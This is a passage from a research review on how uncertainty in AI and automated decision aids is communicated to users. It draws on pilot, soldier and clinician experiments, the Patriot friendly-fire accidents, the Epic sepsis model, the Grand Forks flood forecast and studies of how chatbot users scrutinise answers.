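Among people who saw only the standard notice, those who knew least about language models trusted them most. The cards reduced trust more among these people than among others. Among better-informed participants, those who had read the cards were more confident about when to use a language model. The tests were exploratory, and the quiz that measured knowledge had only two questions. After a correction for the ten tests reported, the result for confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant, but the result for trust (p = 0.033) would not.

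Many participants wrote in their comments that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a warning could name a specific action. For example, below an answer about a drug dose, a chatbot could tell the user to compare the dose with the one on the package leaflet. This would be easier to act on than "AI can make mistakes".

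## Experiments with pilots, soldiers and clinicians

Experiments with professionals can test whether statements of uncertainty help people who have useful knowledge of their own but little time to apply it. A pilot whose aircraft is icing up has to keep flying while deciding what to do, and has much less time than someone at home, who can usually check a chatbot's advice before acting. Pilots also know more about flying than most online workers know about skin cancer or house prices.

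### Updated confidence for pilots

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can make that part stall, which means that air no longer flows over it smoothly enough for it to work. Pilots usually recover from a wing stall by pushing the nose down and from a tail stall by pulling back. A pilot who confuses the two can make the stall worse.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence, which concerns behaviour uncertainty.

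The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

The reversals suggest that a confidence figure can be useful even after someone has acted on the advice. Suppose the aid reports ice on the wings, the pilot responds accordingly, and the aircraft doesn't recover. If the ice really is on the wings, this happens 10% of the time. If it is on the tail, it happens 80% of the time. The failure therefore divides the odds in favour of the wings by 8:

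| Aid's confidence in "wings" | Odds before | Odds after the failed response | Chance that the ice is on the wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 70% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 1 to 5.3 | 16% |

A pilot who saw 60% should try the opposite response, but one who saw 95% should probably persist. A pilot who knows only that the aid is right 80% of the time would switch in both cases.

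In most of the online experiments, participants had to give a final answer before learning whether it was right. The pilots could act, see how the aircraft responded and correct themselves. They could also feel how it was handling, which gave them some evidence of their own. Either difference may explain why confidence information improved the pilots' results but not those in the income experiment.

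The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 15 pilots. An experiment this small has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, which is large, and a lower chance of detecting smaller differences. Statistically significant effects found in small experiments also tend to be overestimates.

### Status displays and command displays

Designers can also change how much of the decision the aid makes. A status display gives a message about the situation, such as "ice on the tail", and leaves the pilot to choose a response, while a command display gives an instruction, such as "pull back".

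In an earlier icing experiment, Sarter and colleagues had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. Pilots with either display handled the icing better than pilots without one when the display's information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. The harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions, perhaps because the pilots had less knowledge to help them notice that the display was wrong.

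Neither display showed uncertainty, but the results suggest that a display can also limit the damage from wrong advice by describing the problem instead of telling the pilot what to do. A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" can compare that with how the aircraft is handling, whereas "pull back" gives the pilot less to check.

Sarter and colleagues conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That follows if both displays help equally when they are right. If commands help more, the choice depends on how often the aid is wrong. Imagine that pilots handle this share of icing encounters safely:

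| | Aid is right | Aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 70% | 70% |
| Status display | 85% | 60% |
| Command display | 90% | 40% |

If the aid is right with probability *p*, the command display beats the status display when:

*p* × 5 > (1 − *p*) × 20

This holds when *p* is above 80%. These percentages are invented, and the cutoff would be higher if commands were only slightly more helpful when right. Accuracy could also vary with conditions, so an aid that is right 95% of the time in ordinary icing might be right only half the time in freezing rain.

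Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, tested a similar choice in conditions that an aid could not handle. Eight helicopter pilots planned routes around bad weather with three displays. The first showed only essentials such as the helicopter, its destinations and the bad weather. The second also suggested a single route. The third showed which routes were possible and left the choice to the pilot. The software behind the last two considered only routes with at most one turn between stops.

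The researchers tested the pilots with each display in 16 situations that the software could not handle. Pilots chose the best solution in 14 of the 16 with both the basic display and the display of possible routes, but in only 6 with the display that suggested a route. Yet they preferred the display that suggested a route, particularly in these situations.

This experiment concerned context uncertainty, because the pilots had to notice that a situation lay outside the software's limits. Friesen and colleagues deliberately chose a simple limit that pilots could learn quickly. Knowing in advance that an aid considers only one turn was apparently not enough to make pilots look for a better route once a plausible one was on the screen. The display of possible routes did no better than the basic one, so the lesson may be to avoid misleading suggestions rather than to add more information. (With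 eight pilots, the 16 situations are not 16 independent tests.)

### When "unknown" may mean a friend

Soldiers have to tell friends from enemies before they shoot. Mistakes can be fatal, as when American Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. One technical aid uses a device on the soldier's rifle that sends a laser signal to the target, and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet that replies. If there is no reply, the target is "unknown" and may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

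A reply of "friend" is therefore much stronger evidence than "unknown". How much "unknown" means depends on how often transponders fail. Take 100 targets, of which 50 are friends and 50 are enemies:

| Transponders that work | "Friend" | "Unknown" | Friends among the "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 60 | 10 (17%) |
| 40% | 20 | 80 | 30 (38%) |

The soldier also has the evidence of their own eyes. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, specifies how strong that evidence should be before the soldier shoots:

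required evidence = (friends / enemies) × (cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy)

If shooting a friend is nine times as bad as sparing an enemy and 80% of transponders work, shooting an "unknown" target is justified only when what the soldier sees is at least (10 / 50) × 9 = 1.8 times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. When only 40% work, this threshold triples to 5.4.

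The theory separates this requirement, called response bias, from sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell friends from enemies. If both kinds of target were equally common and both mistakes equally bad, someone with a sensitivity of 2 would shoot 84% of enemies and 16% of friends. With the requirements just calculated, that person should shoot 76% of "unknown" enemies and 10% of "unknown" friends when 80% of transponders work, but only 56% and 3% when 40% work.

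Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) used this idea to measure reliance, as Bryant (2009) explains in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a report on Canadian military research. They calculated each participant's response bias from how many enemies and friends the participant shot, and compared it with the best possible value. A person who needs the same evidence before shooting whether 80% or 40% of transponders work is ignoring the aid's reliability. This is a better measure than agreement with the aid, because the aid's "unknown" response doesn't recommend any action.

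Participants found it difficult to estimate the aid's reliability themselves. Telling them the true figure led to more appropriate trust and reliance. The figure described behaviour uncertainty for the aid as a whole rather than for a particular target.

Participants who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. Belief and reliance were not strongly correlated, which Bryant takes as a sign that belief affects reliance through trust. That is possible, but one would also expect a weak correlation if the links from belief to trust and from trust to reliance were both imperfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between belief and reliance would be only about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which a small experiment could easily miss.

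Neyedli and colleagues (2011) tested ways to display the reliability figure. One design was a graphic that became dimmer and more broken up as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion. They also compared showing reliability and the identification together with showing them separately. The degrading graphic improved participants' ability to tell friends from enemies. Participants relied on the system more appropriately when the display was combined, so that anyone who read "unknown" also saw how reliable that answer was.

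A briefing can also change how readily soldiers identify someone as an enemy. In another Canadian experiment, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each person they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. Before some sets of encounters, they read a warning of a general threat. They then reported enemies more often and mistook friends or neutrals for enemies slightly more often, but were not significantly better at recognising real enemies. A general warning, like a chatbot's standing disclaimer, can change people's willingness to act without helping them decide which cases to act on.

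### Threat estimates in virtual reality

In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) displayed an uncertain estimate directly in soldiers' view. They recruited 36 active-duty American soldiers and analysed data from 29, excluding four for reasons such as discomfort or very poor performance and three because eye-tracking data suggested drowsiness.

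In each trial, a figure walked toward the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier identified it as a friend or an enemy from its camouflage. Some wore one side's pattern, while others wore a blend with as little as 51% of that pattern. The soldiers also had to watch nearby windows for civilians, which added to their workload.

A box surrounded the figure in all three conditions. In two of them, a bar or a row of ten dots above it also showed the system's estimate of the threat, from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy". The estimate changed ten times a second, and the size of the fluctuations reflected the system's uncertainty, an idea taken from hypothetical outcome plots. The estimate became steadier and more accurate as the figure approached. This was again behaviour uncertainty.

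There was little evidence that the threat estimates changed the overall error rate. Soldiers were wrong 48% of the time when the camouflage was most blended, close to the error rate expected from guessing, and 27% of the time when it was unblended. They misjudged 40% of the distant figures and 30% of the near ones.

One reason may be that the soldiers decided quickly, in 3.3 seconds on average, because the game awarded points and there was a small chance that an enemy would shoot first. A person walking at 2 metres a second covers less than 7 metres in that time, so the soldiers often decided while the estimate was still close to its least accurate.

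The estimates did seem to change which mistakes soldiers made. With unblended camouflage, soldiers were normally cautious about calling someone an enemy, so they were wrong less often when they did:

| Figure and display | Wrong when soldiers said "enemy" | Wrong when soldiers said "friend" |
|---|---|---|
| Near, box only | 10% | 34% |
| Near, with dots | 5% | 28% |
| Distant, box only | 18% | 38% |
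| Distant, with dots | 33% | 37% |

For distant figures, the dots nearly removed the difference. Gardony and colleagues report the same effect for the bar, but that evidence is harder to assess because one of the bar's error rates for distant figures is published as 39%, outside its own interval of 1% to 22%.

Gardony and colleagues interpret the loss of caution as a sign that soldiers trusted the system more when the figure was hard to see. Relying more on an aid can be sensible when visibility is poor, but it doesn't seem to have helped here. With the dots, a third of the distant figures that soldiers called enemies were friends, and their "friend" answers were no more accurate than without the dots. The intervals for the two "enemy" error rates overlap considerably (6% to 34% without the dots and 20% to 47% with them), so the increase could be partly due to chance.

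The display may also have encouraged soldiers to use the wrong threshold. If shooting a friend is nine times as bad as sparing an enemy, a soldier should shoot only if the chance of an enemy is above 90%. But six filled dots out of ten already make "enemy" look like the better answer. A threat display could mark the 90% threshold to show that six dots fall short of it.

The experiment can't show whether the estimates made soldiers faster or slower. A coding error added a variable delay of about a second to response times for distant figures but not for near ones, and the researchers left response times out of their analysis.

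### The transparency model for uncrewed vehicles

An operator who supervises several uncrewed vehicles receives whole plans rather than single labels. To decide what the operator needs to know about a plan, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed a model in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. It builds on a theory by the engineer Mica Endsley, which divides awareness of a situation into perceiving its elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The model has three corresponding levels of information, which a convoy aid might show like this:

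- **Level 1: the plan.** This covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. "The convoy should take the northern road."
- **Level 2: the reasoning.** This covers why the system chose the plan and which constraints it considered. "The southern bridge can't carry trucks over 20 tonnes."
- **Level 3: the projected outcome.** This covers what the system expects to happen, the chance of success and the uncertainty of the projection. "The convoy has an 80% chance of arriving by noon."

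Chen and colleagues do not think operators always need the plan, the reasoning behind it and its likely outcome. Someone with little time may need only the plan and the outcome, so the reasoning might be the first thing to leave out. However, the reasoning would help a commander notice that the aid has failed to account for a second bridge.

This model places uncertainty at the third level and treats it mostly as outcome uncertainty, but the other levels can be uncertain too. The weight of the trucks may be uncertain, which affects the aid's reasoning, or it may be unclear whether the aid's software has ever handled a similar road, which is context uncertainty. A display that followed the model literally could give an exact chance of success without showing that the truck weight behind it is doubtful.

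Chen and colleagues also describe a mistake that the usual measures of reliance can miss, in which an operator correctly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. If there are only two roads, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but if four vehicles can each go to any of five places, there are 5^4 = 625 possible assignments, and rejecting one gives the operator little help in choosing among the other 624. Showing the operator a second plan for comparison may therefore be more useful than stating that the first is "60% likely to succeed".

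*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* describes an experiment in which participants directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle with help from software that recommended a best and a second-best plan for each mission. Each participant worked with three levels of transparency, so the researchers could compare the same person's decisions across displays.

Showing uncertainty had mixed effects in related experiments. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated an interface for managing uncrewed vehicles, reports that participants performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface when it showed uncertainty, but seemed to find it less usable. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which covers two studies, found that transparency in general improved performance, usability and trust, but that showing uncertainty could reduce usability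 and trust. In the two studies in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), trust rose as the interface showed more information, but stopped rising once it included uncertainty.

Lower trust can be appropriate, as Chen and colleagues argued that people should trust a system less when they learn it is unreliable. Usability ratings are also a poor substitute for measuring performance, since Friesen's helicopter pilots preferred the display with which they made the worst decisions. A designer who chose a display by asking operators which they liked could easily remove the uncertainty information that was helping them.

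### Time pressure and workload

Chen and colleagues expected operators' workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen, although they thought designers could offset this if the system did calculations for the operator and combined figures in one graphic. The studies in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* suggest that the increase is avoidable, because participants could benefit from greater transparency without reporting a higher workload.

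Even a small delay can matter when decisions arrive quickly. Suppose an operator has a minute to identify 20 targets, takes 5 seconds to check each one, and has to guess the rest. Checked targets are right 80% of the time and guesses 50%. Now suppose an uncertainty display raises accuracy on checked targets to 90% but adds 2.5 seconds to each check:

| | Checked | Guessed | Expected correct |
|---|---|---|---|
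| Without the display | 12 | 8 | 12 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.5 = 13.6 |
| With the display | 8 | 12 | 8 × 0.9 + 12 × 0.5 = 13.2 |

The operator does slightly worse overall, even though the display improves every decision when the operator has time to use it. An experiment that gave people unlimited time for each target would show only the improvement.

Uncertainty information can also save time by showing which cases need attention. An operator who could see at a glance that the system was nearly certain about ten of the twenty targets would have enough time to check the other ten. This works only if the system's confidence figures are informative, and the operator would still miss any mistakes among the ten left unchecked.

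The information also has to be visible when the operator needs it. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) compared two ways of showing the probability that software had correctly identified targets on a military map. One put the probabilities in labels beside the targets. The other used a dot and showed the details only when the user moved the pointer over it. Researchers paused a simulated battle at decision points to test what users knew about the situation. Users knew most with the labels, which they could read without moving the pointer. The sample was small, and permanent labels might clutter a map with hundreds of targets.

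### Uncertain diagnoses for clinicians

Clinicians often have more time than a soldier facing an approaching figure, but they have many cases to get through. *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making* (Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian, 2025) reports an online experiment on behaviour uncertainty with 101 health professionals and advanced medical students. Each participant received diagnostic recommendations from an AI system, with either no information about its uncertainty, a moderate amount or a large amount.

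Both the moderate and the large amount of information gave participants a more accurate understanding of the system and reduced their cognitive load, the mental effort a task requires. Extra information therefore doesn't always make a task feel harder. A doctor who knows which diagnosis is doubtful may spend less effort wondering about the others.

A statistical analysis linked these two improvements to more appropriate reliance. It found no such link for perceived transparency (how open participants felt the system was about its workings), and the large amount of information did not increase it.

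Jaki and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of information best supports appropriate reliance, but their results don't clearly show this. Moderate and large amounts both improved the two factors linked to reliance. The large amount fell short on perceived transparency, but that was not linked to reliance. A better argument for the moderate amount may be that it achieved similar benefits with less to read.

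The analysis also can't show that understanding the system better caused participants to rely on it more appropriately. The researchers randomly assigned how much information participants received, but not how well they understood the system. More careful participants might have understood it better and also relied on it more appropriately. With about 34 people in each group, the experiment would often miss differences smaller than about two thirds of a standard deviation.

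The participants had no patients waiting and no colleagues interrupting them. A radiologist working through a long list of scans might pay less attention to the same uncertainty information, or might depend on it more.

### What simulators and online studies can show

A simulator can show what happens after a decision. McGuirl and Sarter could record whether an aircraft stalled and whether the pilot reversed a failing response. An online question would probably have missed the reversals, because the respondent would have no aircraft to watch. Simulators can also make people handle several tasks at once, and a moving cockpit can give pilots physical cues that a web page can't.

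Online experiments can recruit more people and compare more designs than simulator studies. *Pilot information requirements for improved in-flight icing decisions* reports a web-based test of icing displays in which 230 pilots each chose routes in four flight scenarios. All the displays led to better decisions than existing text reports of icing. An experiment with two groups of 115 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 standard deviations. With two groups of 15, the difference would have to be about one standard deviation to give the same chance. Researchers could use an online study to narrow ten designs down to the best two, then test those in a simulator.

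That experiment also shows that online participants can have relevant training. Training can change how people see a situation as well as how well they respond to it. *Leading the Convoy* found that military and civilian participants in a simulated convoy decision perceived the situation differently and made different choices, so a display that improves students' decisions might not have the same effect on officers.

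Simulators introduce their own biases. A pilot who has come to test an icing aid expects ice, whereas one on a routine flight may have gone months without it. Soldiers who shoot a simulated comrade lose only points in a game. In one of the Canadian experiments, changing how participants activated the identification aid and the form of its signals affected how much they trusted it, but generally not how much they relied on it. Trust ratings from a simulator may therefore transfer less well to real equipment than measurements of what people did.

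More realistic tests are usually small. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports a test in which 12 soldiers fired real rifles at targets while wearing goggles that reduced their vision. The rifles carried an identification system that was either 100% or 60% reliable.

The Canadian researchers also planned to test their findings in a field exercise. They considered one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in July 2008, but it offered no direct way to measure the relevant decisions. The forward air controllers, who make some of the most important identifications, were also helping to run the exercise instead of taking part. Bryant explains that organisers are reluctant to change an exercise for an experiment because the changes would interfere with training. The team never found a suitable exercise and abandoned the test.

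## Accidents, failed forecasts and records of use

Investigations of real failures can show what operators did with uncertain advice when lives depended on it. Investigators can often reconstruct what was on the screen and what engineers already knew about the system's limits. It is much harder to establish whether the operators would have decided differently if someone had told them about those limits.

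### A Tornado classified as a missile

On 22 March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot is a missile-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, reports that the battery's crew saw a radar symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming directly toward them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

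This was behaviour uncertainty, and the evidence behind the symbol was weak:

- The software's criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met them when it began its descent.
- The battery sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
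- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery's equipment.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider picture of aircraft in the area.

As in the Canadian experiments on combat identification, a missing reply could mean a broken transponder. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted identification system performed very poorly in the war, as it already had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed this known weakness.

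The crew had little reason to suspect any of this. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on teaching them to identify false alarms. This crew followed the rules for self-defence and fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The number of friendly aircraft also made false alarms likely. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have given about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its missile warnings would then have been false, even though it classified 99.99% of friendly flights correctly. The share could have been higher still for warnings of anti-radiation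 missiles, because all nine real targets were ballistic missiles.

### Two accounts of the second accident

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook it for a missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

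If the same fault misled both batteries, the second report added little evidence. Treating it as independent confirmation would be the double counting described earlier, with other operators in place of an AI system. Central Command's summary doesn't include the reason the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile, so it is unclear how independent their errors were.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army's research laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Radar interference, he writes, had created a false track where there was no missile. After the Tornado accident, commanders had kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. When the track appeared, an officer at the command centre ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries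 were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, and it fired as soon as a launcher was available. The missile's seeker then searched for a target and found the F/A-18.

The accounts conflict on whether the officer meant to fire. They may also conflict on blame, since Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended a reprimand, while Central Command's spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. (Both could be true if someone overruled the board.)

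If Hawley is right, the officer was wrong both about whether the track was real and about what the system would do next. The second mistake involves another kind of behaviour uncertainty. A confidence figure for the track would not have corrected that mistake, but a warning that the launchers would fire as soon as they were ready might have.

After the second accident, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask when a ballistic missile is approaching. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how the new rule would have affected the defence against them.

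### The Epic sepsis model

A single accident can reveal that a classification was wrong, but finding out that a system works less well in a new place takes many cases. The best-known example in medicine concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat early with antibiotics. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed the original version on data from three health systems.

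Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, which was within Epic's recommended range, their figures give these results:

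| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A doctor who knew only Epic's figures would have expected the model to perform much better.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it processes in use, may explain part of the gap. Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently, which may explain another part. The comparison therefore can't show how much the move to a new hospital worsened the model's performance. Even so, Epic's figures were a poor guide to the performance that this hospital would measure.

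Epic replied that the researchers had left out the analysis and tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. That is a fair objection to the alert figures, since a different threshold would change the numbers of missed cases and false alarms. But a different threshold can't improve the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Retraining the model can improve it, and in 2022 Epic revised the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

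Later tests of the original version found similar problems. Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that performance varied across nine hospitals in one network, and was worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more other illnesses. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model at Michigan again. When they counted only scores from before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis, the AUC fell to about 0.5. The model may have been detecting signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered, in which case an alert would tell them little new.

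Even so, the model could be useful in the right setting. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients in Cleveland to usual care or to care in which doctors and pharmacists also received the model's alerts. Patients in the alert group typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for those in usual care. The pharmacists' involvement may explain some of that difference.

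None of these results automatically apply to a version that a hospital has retrained. The hospital's doctors would need figures from their own patients, and new figures whenever the patients or the treatment changed much.

### The Grand Forks flood

In early 1997, the US National Weather Service forecast that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota, if the spring brought normal rain and snow. The city prepared its flood defences for slightly more than that. In April the river rose above 54 feet and flooded much of the city.

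The forecast came from hydrological models, not AI, but the city used it much as an operator uses a model's advice. The forecast involved outcome uncertainty. Nate Silver writes in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that past forecasts had a margin of error of about nine feet either way, so levees built for 51 feet had roughly a 35% chance of failing. He also reports that forecasters left out the margin because they feared people would lose confidence in the forecast.

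A second figure, 47.5 feet, was issued with the 49-foot figure, but it assumed no more rain or snow and was not a lower bound on the error. Pielke (1999) found in *Who Decides?* that people interpreted the forecast in different ways, and some took 49 feet as the most the river would reach. A number from an AI system can mislead people in the same way if it depends on an assumption, such as normal weather, that isn't explained on the screen.

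### Training, staffing, time and automatic modes

In all three cases, information about uncertainty existed or could have been worked out, but it did not reach the people who needed it. The cases don't establish that having it would have changed what those people did. Investigators also start from a bad result, which makes missing information look more decisive than it may have been. Patriot crews had the same training and much the same displays when they fired at the nine real missiles, and those engagements succeeded or probably did.

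The Patriot accidents have several other explanations. Two of the system's 11 engagements were friendly fire, and a general asked the U.S. Army Research Laboratory to examine the part people played. According to *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, the main shortfall the laboratory found was that operators had lost effective control. It recommended rethinking the automation and re-examining how much expertise crews need. A British defence minister told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado (Caplin, 2004).

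Training and staffing are strong candidate explanations for the accidents. Hawley writes that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army gave crews less training, rewarded rote drills in that training, and staffed crews with less experienced operators. He had warned of such problems in a 1992 paper. He has an interest in being proved right, but he wrote the paper 11 years before the accidents, so it is less subject to hindsight bias than most explanations.

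The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, among other changes. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when crews faced situations they had not trained for. This suggests that telling operators a system is fallible is not enough. It is weaker evidence against training in general, because Hawley also thinks the courses were still too short.

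A warning is useful only if the operator has time to act on it. A crew with a minute to decide can't investigate a faulty transponder, though it might wait 20 seconds for the track to change. Grand Forks had about two months between the forecast and the flood and could have raised its levees further, so the missing margin of error is a more convincing cause there than in Kuwait.

The case against automatic modes needs qualifying. The Defense Science Board accepted that crews would need a largely automatic system against heavy missile attacks, but criticised it as poorly suited to a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. In the Tornado accident, the crew launched the missile themselves, so requiring a person's approval was not enough to prevent it.

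A confidence figure might not have been enough either. If the crew considered being hit by a missile as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, they should have fired at any probability above 50%. A display of "missile, 70%" would not have changed their decision, though "missile, 10%" should have stopped them. Nobody knows what figure a calibrated system would have shown. Such a system would have had to account for the faulty identification equipment and the number of friendly aircraft, neither of which the software's criteria covered.

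More recent accidents have a similar mix of causes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Janes reported that Navy investigators blamed too little joint training, a lack of backup on the ship and poor cohesion across the ships in its group.

Researchers cannot separate these causes in an accident that has already happened, because they would have to change one cause and leave the rest alone, as the Cleveland trial did by assigning alerts at random.

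### Scrutiny in conversations with language models

Unlike accident reports, records of everyday use include ordinary exchanges as well as failures. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 98,007 conversations with chatbots. About half came from a collection of publicly shared conversations, and the rest from users who had agreed to let researchers record their ChatGPT conversations. Biswas and Lin paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs.

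A language model labelled each pair. *Checking* meant asking for a source or for confirmation, such as "Are you sure?". *Challenging* meant disputing the answer or offering a correction. *Accepting* meant carrying on without doing either. The team excluded about a quarter of the pairs because the answer made no checkable claim or the reply didn't engage with it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 answers.

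One person reviewed 200 examples of each label without seeing the model's decision, and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones. But the reviewer didn't look for checks and challenges that the model had missed, so the true rate of scrutiny could be higher or lower.

The team then searched the answers for cues that might precede scrutiny. The table shows how many times higher the ratio of checking to accepting, or of challenging to accepting, was when a cue was present, so a value of 1 means no difference. The figures are adjusted for differences in topic, chatbot, answer length and position in the conversation.

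| Cue in the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Confident wording | 0.96 | 1.08 |

Uncertain wording had a very small association with checking. If users normally checked 12 answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check about 13 when the answer sounded uncertain. Suggestions to verify had a larger one, which fits Zhou and colleagues' proposal that warnings name a specific action. (The value for confident wording and checking could be due to chance.)

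The association also depended on the task. When people wanted technical help, uncertain wording was associated with slightly more checking (1.08) and less challenging (0.86). Someone fixing a computer may take "this might be the driver" as an invitation to investigate. Overall, though, the cues were poor predictors of what users did next. The topic, type of request and position in the conversation were somewhat better predictors.

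Some of the cues were hard to detect reliably. The reviewer read about 20 answers that the software had flagged for uncertain wording, and only 72% of them contained it. Random errors of this kind usually make an association look weaker than it is.

Users also questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five usable exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers in the tenth with the most scrutiny. A user who had just questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of that gap came from differences between conversations rather than from one question leading to another.

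Many answers gave users little to check. About 32% referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. After allowing for false matches, Biswas and Lin estimate that references to authority outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1. Some chatbots may have displayed sources on screen that the saved records don't include.

These associations can't show that a cue caused the scrutiny, because a chatbot may express doubt mostly about hard questions, which people might check anyway. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, however, first-person doubt added at random led to more web searches.

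The records also don't show whether an answer was correct, so they can't be used to tell whether users questioned the incorrect ones. A challenge might correct a mistake or introduce one. Someone who looked up a claim elsewhere, found it correct and carried on would count as accepting it. Because every pair needs a reply, the data leave out any final answer that a user read and acted on without writing back.

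## What users and official rules say should be communicated

Accident reports and chat records show what operators did with uncertain advice, but rarely what they wanted to know. Researchers can ask operators, and laws and military policies state what developers must provide. The answers and rules are evidence of what people and institutions want, which may not be what works. For example, the helicopter pilots in Friesen's study preferred the display with which they made the worst choices.

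### A forecast for nurse planners

Ward managers in German hospitals usually write shift plans four to ten weeks ahead. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues built a prototype to help them (*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, 2026). For each shift in the next 30 days, it forecasts how many nurses the patients will need and how many will be absent unexpectedly. It also highlights days with too few or too many staff. Twelve of the 16 people who tested it were ward managers or their assistants, and the other four were nurses.

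Everyone used three versions. The first showed each forecast as a line. The second added a lighter band for the 95% range and a note that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. The third also compared the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. The band was mainly about outcome uncertainty, while the comparison was about behaviour uncertainty.

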